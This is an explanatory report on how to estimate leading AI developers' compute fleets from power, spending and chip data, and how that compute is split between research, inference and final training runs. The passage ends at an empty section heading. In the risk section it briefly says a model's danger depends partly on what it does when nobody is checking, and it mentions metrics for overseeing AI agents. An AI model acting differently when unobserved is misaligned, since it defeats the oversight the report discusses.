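# Compute concentration among leading AI developers and the capabilities of their unreleased models

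## What is compute, and why might it foretell a model's abilities?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most capable systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out research tasks. Building a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and several months, and few companies can afford it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026.

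A developer often has a new model working for weeks or months before releasing it, and outsiders cannot test it during that time. A government that wants warning of a dangerous model, or a competitor that wants to know how far behind it is, needs other evidence. The obvious evidence is the developer's chips, which cost billions of dollars, fill buildings that satellites can photograph, and leave traces in electricity contracts and company accounts. If more compute makes better models, an estimate of a developer's chips is also a rough forecast of how capable its next release will be.

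Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that compute was the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. It estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many, to train GPT-4 (2023). GPT-4 was noticeably more capable. A change in training methods in late 2024 has since weakened the connection between compute and capabilities.

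### Chips, operations and gigawatts

"Compute" can mean either the chips a company has available on a given day or the number of operations a particular job used. Engineers count operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The number of operations a job uses depends on how many chips the company assigns to it and for how long.

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so Epoch AI expresses them all as a number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplies by the number of chips. Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, lists twice that speed for the H100, 3,958 trillion, but that figure applies only to calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Google's own TPUv7 runs about 2.3 times as fast as an H100,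 so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and the speed at which a chip moves data. Epoch AI therefore considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and rougher for other work.

For a total, the sum is:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30 percent utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run would use about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than the estimate for GPT-4. Running the same chips for 50 days would give half as much, so two developers with identical fleets can train models of very different size.

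Companies seldom publish chip counts, but some disclose the electrical capacity of their data centres in gigawatts (billions of watts). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that capacity into a number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, about 1,275 with its share of the server, and about 1,450 with networking and other computing equipment. One gigawatt therefore runs about 690,000 H100s. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs about 2,090 watts and matches two and a half H100s, so one gigawatt of GB200s provides 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Cooling and power losses add another 10 to 70 percent to a building's demand, and companies do not always make clear whether their figures include them. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 corresponded to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents,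 give or take roughly a quarter.

### From first experiments to release

Work on a model begins with experiments. Researchers train many smaller models to find out which data and designs work, generate artificial training text, and sometimes train models that never reach the public. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher whose remarks appear in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, explained that a company wants to be sure it has the method right before it commits to a long and costly run. This exploration uses a lot of chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs behind released models took only 10 to 23 percent of each company's compute spending on research and development (R&D).

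The final training run, which produces the model, starts with pretraining. The model works through a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the one that came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats pretraining as the source of the model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways to harness it.

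Developers track pretraining with a number called the pretraining loss. If p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next fragment of text, the loss is the average of −ln p over text that the developer kept out of training. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options each time. The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI uses its own internal program code, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of a developer that uses other text.

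In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which keeps their arithmetic units less busy than pretraining does. For years, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in all later training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make reinforcement learning work well at larger scale, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

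Once a model is finished, the company's staff can test it and may use it for programming and research. This takes inference compute, the compute for running a trained model, and can go on for a long time before customers get access. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that a chart Anthropic published in December 2026 included three internal models, from August, September and November, that the public could not use. After release, paying customers' requests also use inference compute for as long as the model stays on sale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024.

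### From chips to risk

To judge how dangerous a model is from its developer's chips, an outsider has to estimate, in order, the developer's total computing capacity, the share that goes to R&D, the size of the final training run, the pretraining loss, the finished model's capability, and the risk it poses. Each of these estimates can go wrong in its own way.

1. Total capacity to R&D compute: a company with a popular product may have to give its new chips to customers.
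2. R&D compute to the final training run: the company can spend the money on experiments, or on several modest models in place of one large one.
3. Final training run to pretraining loss: better data and algorithms let a rival reach the same loss with far fewer operations.
4. Pretraining loss to capability: reinforcement learning adds abilities that the loss does not measure.
5. Capability to risk: the danger also depends on the model's safeguards, on who has access to it, and on what it tends to do when nobody is checking.

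In one well-documented case, pretraining loss failed to predict capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, loss can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that separated o3 from GPT-4o.

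The size of the final training run has also turned out to be a poor guide, at least at Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. That figure is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4. The largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, and three years of growth at the lower rate would have taken them from GPT-4's level past 10²⁷ FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Because he said only "most", Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting him, as a commenter noted on *backslashN's Shortform*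 (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

Even if no step in the estimate fails outright, the errors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of R&D spending at the companies Denain and Wu studied. An estimate of the size of a developer's final run based only on these ranges could be off by a factor of four, which is about a year of growth at the pre-2024 pace. Any guess about algorithms would add further error.

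OpenAI and Anthropic both published their pretraining losses in late 2026, so outsiders estimating their models' abilities can now start from those losses instead of counting chips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this approach and reported that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Estimates of the company's chip fleet showed steady growth of about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the faster fall in loss must be at least partly due to larger training runs, better methods or both. Both companies published their losses voluntarily, however, and either can stop.

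### Three meanings of concentration

When people say that a few companies dominate AI compute, they may mean that those companies own the chips, use them, or carry out the largest training runs. The ranking of companies depends on which of these they mean.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these companies mainly rent their compute to others, supply it to their own AI laboratories, and use it to run products such as the systems that choose which advertisements people see. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

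Counting compute by who uses it gives quite different results from counting it by who owns it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had more compute available than OpenAI. If Anthropic rents a chip in a Google data centre, the chip counts towards Google's total by ownership and Anthropic's by use. Use is the better measure for forecasting the next model, because a developer can train on rented chips as well as its own. Ownership matters more to a government that wants to know who holds the records or who could cut off a developer's compute.

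Even a developer's largest training run may use only part of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s at the end of that year, so the run used about a tenth to a quarter of the year-end fleet. A rival with half as many chips could have matched the run by committing twice the share. GPT-4.5's larger training run did not keep it ahead for long. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute, but Epoch AI judged it better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

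## How much compute does each leading developer have?

Among the leading developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity year by year. Outsiders estimate the others' capacity from company accounts, chip sales, press reports and satellite images of data centres. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of all the compute that five developers had available at the end of 2025, whether for research, training or serving customers. Each estimate comes with an interval that should contain the true number with 90 percent probability.

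| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division, and SpaceXAI is SpaceX's. The documentation behind the estimates lists a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI (635,000), but this does not change the ranking.

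It is unclear which developer had the most compute. DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, so DeepMind may have had far more compute than OpenAI or far less. Anthropic could have had more than DeepMind, and Meta could have had more than Anthropic. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, although the low end of Meta's interval overlaps with SpaceXAI's.

The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, yet Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money by then and had spent more than twice as much on compute during the year. Overlapping intervals can also make a ranking look less certain than it is when the estimates share a source of error. In Epoch AI's example, if two companies both own Nvidia chips, an error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales would raise or lower both companies' figures together without changing their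 order.

### From gigawatts to chips

To estimate OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI starts with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 and converts that figure in three steps.

1. Power: OpenAI rounded its figure to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so it could be off by 50 megawatts either way. There is also a 10 percent chance, in Epoch AI's judgement, that the figure includes cooling and power losses, in which case the computing equipment drew less. With a further allowance for mistakes in OpenAI's own number, the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts and the interval runs from 1,441 to 2,291.
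2. Chip mix: OpenAI rented almost only Nvidia chips in 2025, mostly on contracts of several years. The model therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia sold, after a delay of six weeks to six months for installation. A longer delay means fewer of the newer and more efficient chips, such as the GB200, and so less compute per gigawatt.
3. Conversion: at each chip's power draw and speed, this comes to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 890,000 per gigawatt.

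The first step is partly circular. One reason to think that 1.9 gigawatts excludes cooling is that including it would give just over a million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. A second method provides a check that does not use the power figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time corresponds to about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

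Anthropic had not disclosed a power figure for 2025. The best available figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was presenting its computing capacity to investors that spring as an advantage over Anthropic, so OpenAI was not a neutral source. Epoch AI therefore gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

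Anthropic's chips also differ from OpenAI's. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which delivers about a quarter less computing power per watt than the other two on average. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power, which gives an average of 865,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt and a total of 1.19 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the total by only 15 percent.

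Known sites offer a check on the memo. Amazon built a data-centre campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, held about 200,000 H100-equivalents and probably served Anthropic too. Together the two sites account for roughly half of the estimated 1.19 million, before counting the many Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rented elsewhere. A total far below a million is therefore unlikely, but the sites provide little evidence of how high the total could be.

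The difficulty with DeepMind and Meta's AI division is that outsiders know roughly how many chips Google and Meta own, but not how the companies divide them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which 3.4 million were in operation. Google's finance chief said that around half of its AI compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, and describes both percentages as largely guesswork. Meta divides its chips between its AI division and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the division gets about half, though its share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

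SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has published chip counts for both. The main doubt is whether part of a second batch of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 was running by New Year.

The totals also depend on what counts as a developer's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI excludes these chips from OpenAI's total, but including them could add up to a quarter to it. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to its models, so its total includes that capacity, which made up roughly 10 percent of it in 2025. Counting both companies the same way would widen OpenAI's lead.

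### Anthropic's low spending in 2025

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. But according to OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of compute, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Bias in the memo is unlikely to explain the difference between these ratios, because OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small, and Anthropic looks larger in the memo than in the spending figures.

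Epoch AI suggests several other reasons. The spending figure covers all of 2025, while the power figure is for the last day of the year, so a company that added most of its chips late would have low spending but high capacity at year's end. Anthropic may also have paid less for its compute, since TPUs and Trainium chips tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's. It probably got less computation per watt, because Trainium2 is less efficient than Nvidia's newest chips. Finally, the two figures may be based on different accounting methods.

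A rough calculation suggests that the spending and power figures could both be right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 209,000. If both fleets grew at a steady rate through 2025, OpenAI averaged about 900,000 during the year and Anthropic about 560,000, or 63 percent as many. To spend only 42 percent as much as OpenAI, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.40 per H100-equivalent per hour against OpenAI's $2.10, or add its chips later in the year than steady growth implies. Either is plausible. This is only weak evidence, though, because the 2024 estimate for Anthropic is itself based on spending.

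### How concentrated is the compute?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, square each company's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five companies of equal size score 5 × 20², or 2,000. With the medians in the table, the index for the five developers is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

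The five developers have close to equal compute, and none dominates the group. The uncertainty in the estimates does not change this much. Even with DeepMind at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the index rises only to about 2,450.

The index also barely changed in 2025. It was about 2,190 at the end of 2024, based on Epoch AI's estimates, although those for DeepMind and Meta are especially rough. Over 2025, the five companies' combined compute grew roughly fourfold, from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled, so the five companies' share of it increased.

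The five developers' share of the world total depends on how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the same estimates of the developers' compute give 51 percent. The 51 percent figure is probably too high, because with a longer delay Google and Meta would also have had fewer of their own chips running. OpenAI alone had between 11 and 15 percent.

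By these figures, others have a lot of compute. Epoch AI lists the likely users as less prominent language-model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and systems for video, biology, robotics and recommendations. The five developers' shares of the 16 million total contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A developer outside the five could find enough chips to train a large model if it could pay for them.

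Ownership is considerably more concentrated. Five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and only two of them, Google and Meta, are also among the five developers. Google alone owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used. The 71 and 38 percent figures are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI mostly counts chips as owned once the manufacturer has delivered them, even if they have not been switched on. Its ownership data also exclude chips smuggled into China.

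### What changed in 2026

The December 2025 estimates were almost a year old by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's position in particular had changed. Its October prospectus for a public share sale gave outsiders audited figures and contract totals in place of press reports. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. The third-quarter figure alone is more than Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in all of 2025.

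According to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter spending, annualized, was almost $40 billion. Comparing Anthropic's highest quarter so far with OpenAI's full year overstates Anthropic's relative spending, but it had clearly risen well above 42 percent of OpenAI's, its share in 2025.

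In 2026, however, spending was a less reliable guide to how many chips a developer had than it was a year earlier, because some of the growth in spending came from higher prices. 钛媒体 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion for short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts.

Part of the extra capacity came from SpaceX, which agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026. Colossus 1 and the Indiana expansion alone would bring Anthropic from 1.19 million H100-equivalents to about 1.67 million, close to OpenAI's level at the end of 2025.

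SpaceX then agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October, and made a smaller deal with Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models. If the chips for Google are Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and Google will pay around $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI assumed a rate of $1.20 to $1.50 for the long contracts that Meta signed in late 2025.

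These deals show how quickly a ranking of developers by the compute they use can change. Colossus 1 held more than 40 percent of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, and a single contract passed it to Anthropic, a competitor. SpaceX was building fast enough to make up for the loss. Its two sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI after the deal. An analyst who counted only buildings and chips would have credited all 1.4 million to SpaceXAI.

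The prospectus also covers compute that Anthropic has yet to receive. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) found commitments of $542 to $567 billion in the October version. The total had reached $900.9 billion by the second amendment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026), and a third amendment followed on 17 November. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly twice the third-quarter rate of spending. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). The deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

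Anthropic rents almost all of this compute. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The company now plans what it calls its own data centres, but Forlini reports that partners will provide the land, power and buildings and lease the compute to Anthropic.

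OpenAI had not published a comparable prospectus, so figures for its commitments come from less direct sources. The newsletter *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts them at $750 billion, against $895 billion for Anthropic. These totals are a poor guide to which company will have more chips in any given year, because the contracts run for different periods and capacity arrives in stages. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that both companies would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If they are right, Anthropic will have roughly caught up.

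### Will two companies end up with most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has worked out how long they could go on growing faster than the rest of the world. Suppose that they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then:

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

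The two companies' combined share of the world's compute would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent in just under five. By then they would have little share left to gain from others, so their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. Sustaining fourfold growth would require investment in chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that, it does not expect progress to stop, since chips would continue to improve and developers could still train new models on the compute they had.

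The timing depends heavily on the two growth rates. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at that rate and the two companies still quadruple theirs each year, they will have 80 percent of the total in three years. If their growth slows to the world's rate, their share will stay the same.

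Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, expects compute to become concentrated quickly. In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August podcast interview, he said that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for Anthropic and OpenAI. He expects annual investment in AI infrastructure to rise from a little over $1 trillion to more than $2 trillion in 2028, and the two companies' share of it to grow.

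His reason is that they can outbid other customers. He says that a megawatt of compute costs roughly $10 to $15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that makes less from each chip cannot afford to pay as much for it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to support large bids. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

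Patel's forecast would not come true if the two companies took only a third of new compute each year. If the world's stock triples in 2026 and they take a third of what is added, their share rises from 18 percent to about 28 percent. To pass half by the end of 2028, with the stock still tripling each year, they would then need about 53 percent of the compute added in 2027 and 2028. That is a large increase from a third, but at the growth rates in Epoch AI's example, they would pass half only a few months later, in early 2029.

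The forecast depends largely on whether each chip continues to earn so much more than it costs. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 percent in the third, partly because of the expensive short-term capacity. Each dollar spent on compute therefore brought in about $1.70, down from $2.10. If the two companies bid against each other for scarce chips, they may drive up their own costs and lose some of the advantage the forecast depends on.

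Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter and attributes it largely to computing costs. But Anthropic spent less on compute than the $17 billion it received in revenue, so most of the loss must have had other causes. The loss is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic cannot afford its chips.

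Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years, and another $15.2 billion to build data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt. Lenders supplied the other $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the leading developers in the near term.

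Their suppliers could be a tighter limit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic while competing with it, and the prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. Google owns many chips but still went to SpaceX for more. If Google kept more of its new chips for DeepMind, Anthropic would have to find chips elsewhere, however much it was prepared to pay.

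## How much of that compute goes into the next model?

AI developers divide their chips among four uses: answering customers' requests, running research experiments, carrying out the final training run of the next model, and running AI agents that do the company's own programming and research. Developers rarely publish the split. Most of what outsiders know comes from spending figures in press reports and, for companies that sell shares to the public, in prospectuses.

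### Customers and research

OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its 2024 compute budget on R&D. Epoch AI estimates that it split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion by Epoch AI's figures, because the total budget grew so fast.

Epoch AI bases its figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40 percent. With revenue of $4.5 billion, that margin implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls these figures "somewhat speculative". The 2026 figures are firmer because they come from Anthropic's prospectus. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that R&D took most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first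 half of the year, and that serving customers took less than a third.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about $7 billion (remainder) | about 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | more than half |
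| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai had few customers to serve and could put nearly all its compute into research. Even so, OpenAI was spending about 25 times as much on R&D compute.

The split also appears to narrow OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. OpenAI's whole fleet was about 46 percent larger than Anthropic's at the end of 2025. If half of OpenAI's fleet and 60 percent of Anthropic's went to R&D, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic had about 720,000, which reduces the lead to about 21 percent. This calculation is rough because it applies a full year's spending shares to fleet sizes on a single day.

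Developers can't switch every chip that serves customers to research. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own clients, the developer may not control the chips, as Epoch AI points out.

### Experiments and final runs

OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million to final training runs. An hour of H100 time typically cost around $2 that year, so $500 million would have bought 250 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, all the final runs together would have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

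Epoch AI reached its figure by estimating the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. It counted everything else as other R&D, including trial runs for final training runs and any full-size models that OpenAI trained but never released. The 10 percent estimate therefore covers only released models, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the other 90 percent went into large models that OpenAI kept internal.

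Much of it probably went to experiments, which have come to need more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations its development took and how fast the hardware was. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that a cap on compute would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically.

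Epoch AI argues that a competitor that learns a leading developer's method could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Based on the 2024 figures, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's R&D budget could have paid for the same final training runs if it had known in advance exactly what to do.

The share that a developer gives to the final run makes a large difference to the size of the model it can train. Suppose that a developer has one million H100-equivalents and runs them at 35 percent of peak 8-bit speed for 100 days:

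1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A final run that gets 5 percent of this compute uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while one that gets 30 percent uses 1.8 × 10²⁷, six times as much. OpenAI's fleet, the largest of the five by median estimate, was less than three times the size of SpaceXAI's, the smallest. A developer with a third of a rival's chips could therefore train the larger model by giving its final run a larger share of its compute.

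OpenAI's decisions show how freely a developer can vary the share of compute it puts into a final training run. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D budget had grown. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI not yet having learned how to scale up reinforcement learning, and having little time to do so because of market pressure.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models must each have used a very small share of its compute. They stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under 2 percent of the total in the example, and Anthropic began the year with more than a million H100-equivalents.

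Small totals like these are hard to interpret without knowing what the developer counted. Developers can use a lot of compute to generate artificial training text and to train small models on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, counts of training compute often leave this work out. A company could use a lot of compute to train a large model, use that model only to teach a smaller one, and release the smaller one with a low official total.

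### Anthropic's allocation figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to coordinate on a slowdown. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company chose compute as a measure partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could help to enforce an agreement.

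In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the research that AI carried out that week, the safety share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they exclude projects that improve both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety filters. It also says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model.

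The two percentages imply that work done by AI used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute. If it had used more, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would have exceeded 6 percent of all R&D compute, the share Anthropic used for safety research of every kind. The true share could be far below half. IT之家 does not specify whether the category covers only running the agents or also the experiments they start.

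Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026 alone. An outsider who assumed that all inference served customers would underestimate how much compute was helping to build the next model.

The figures IT之家 reports do not separate experiments from final runs. They give some indication of Anthropic's priorities in one week of July, but a forecaster could not use them to estimate the size of the company's next model.

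### How many chips can train together

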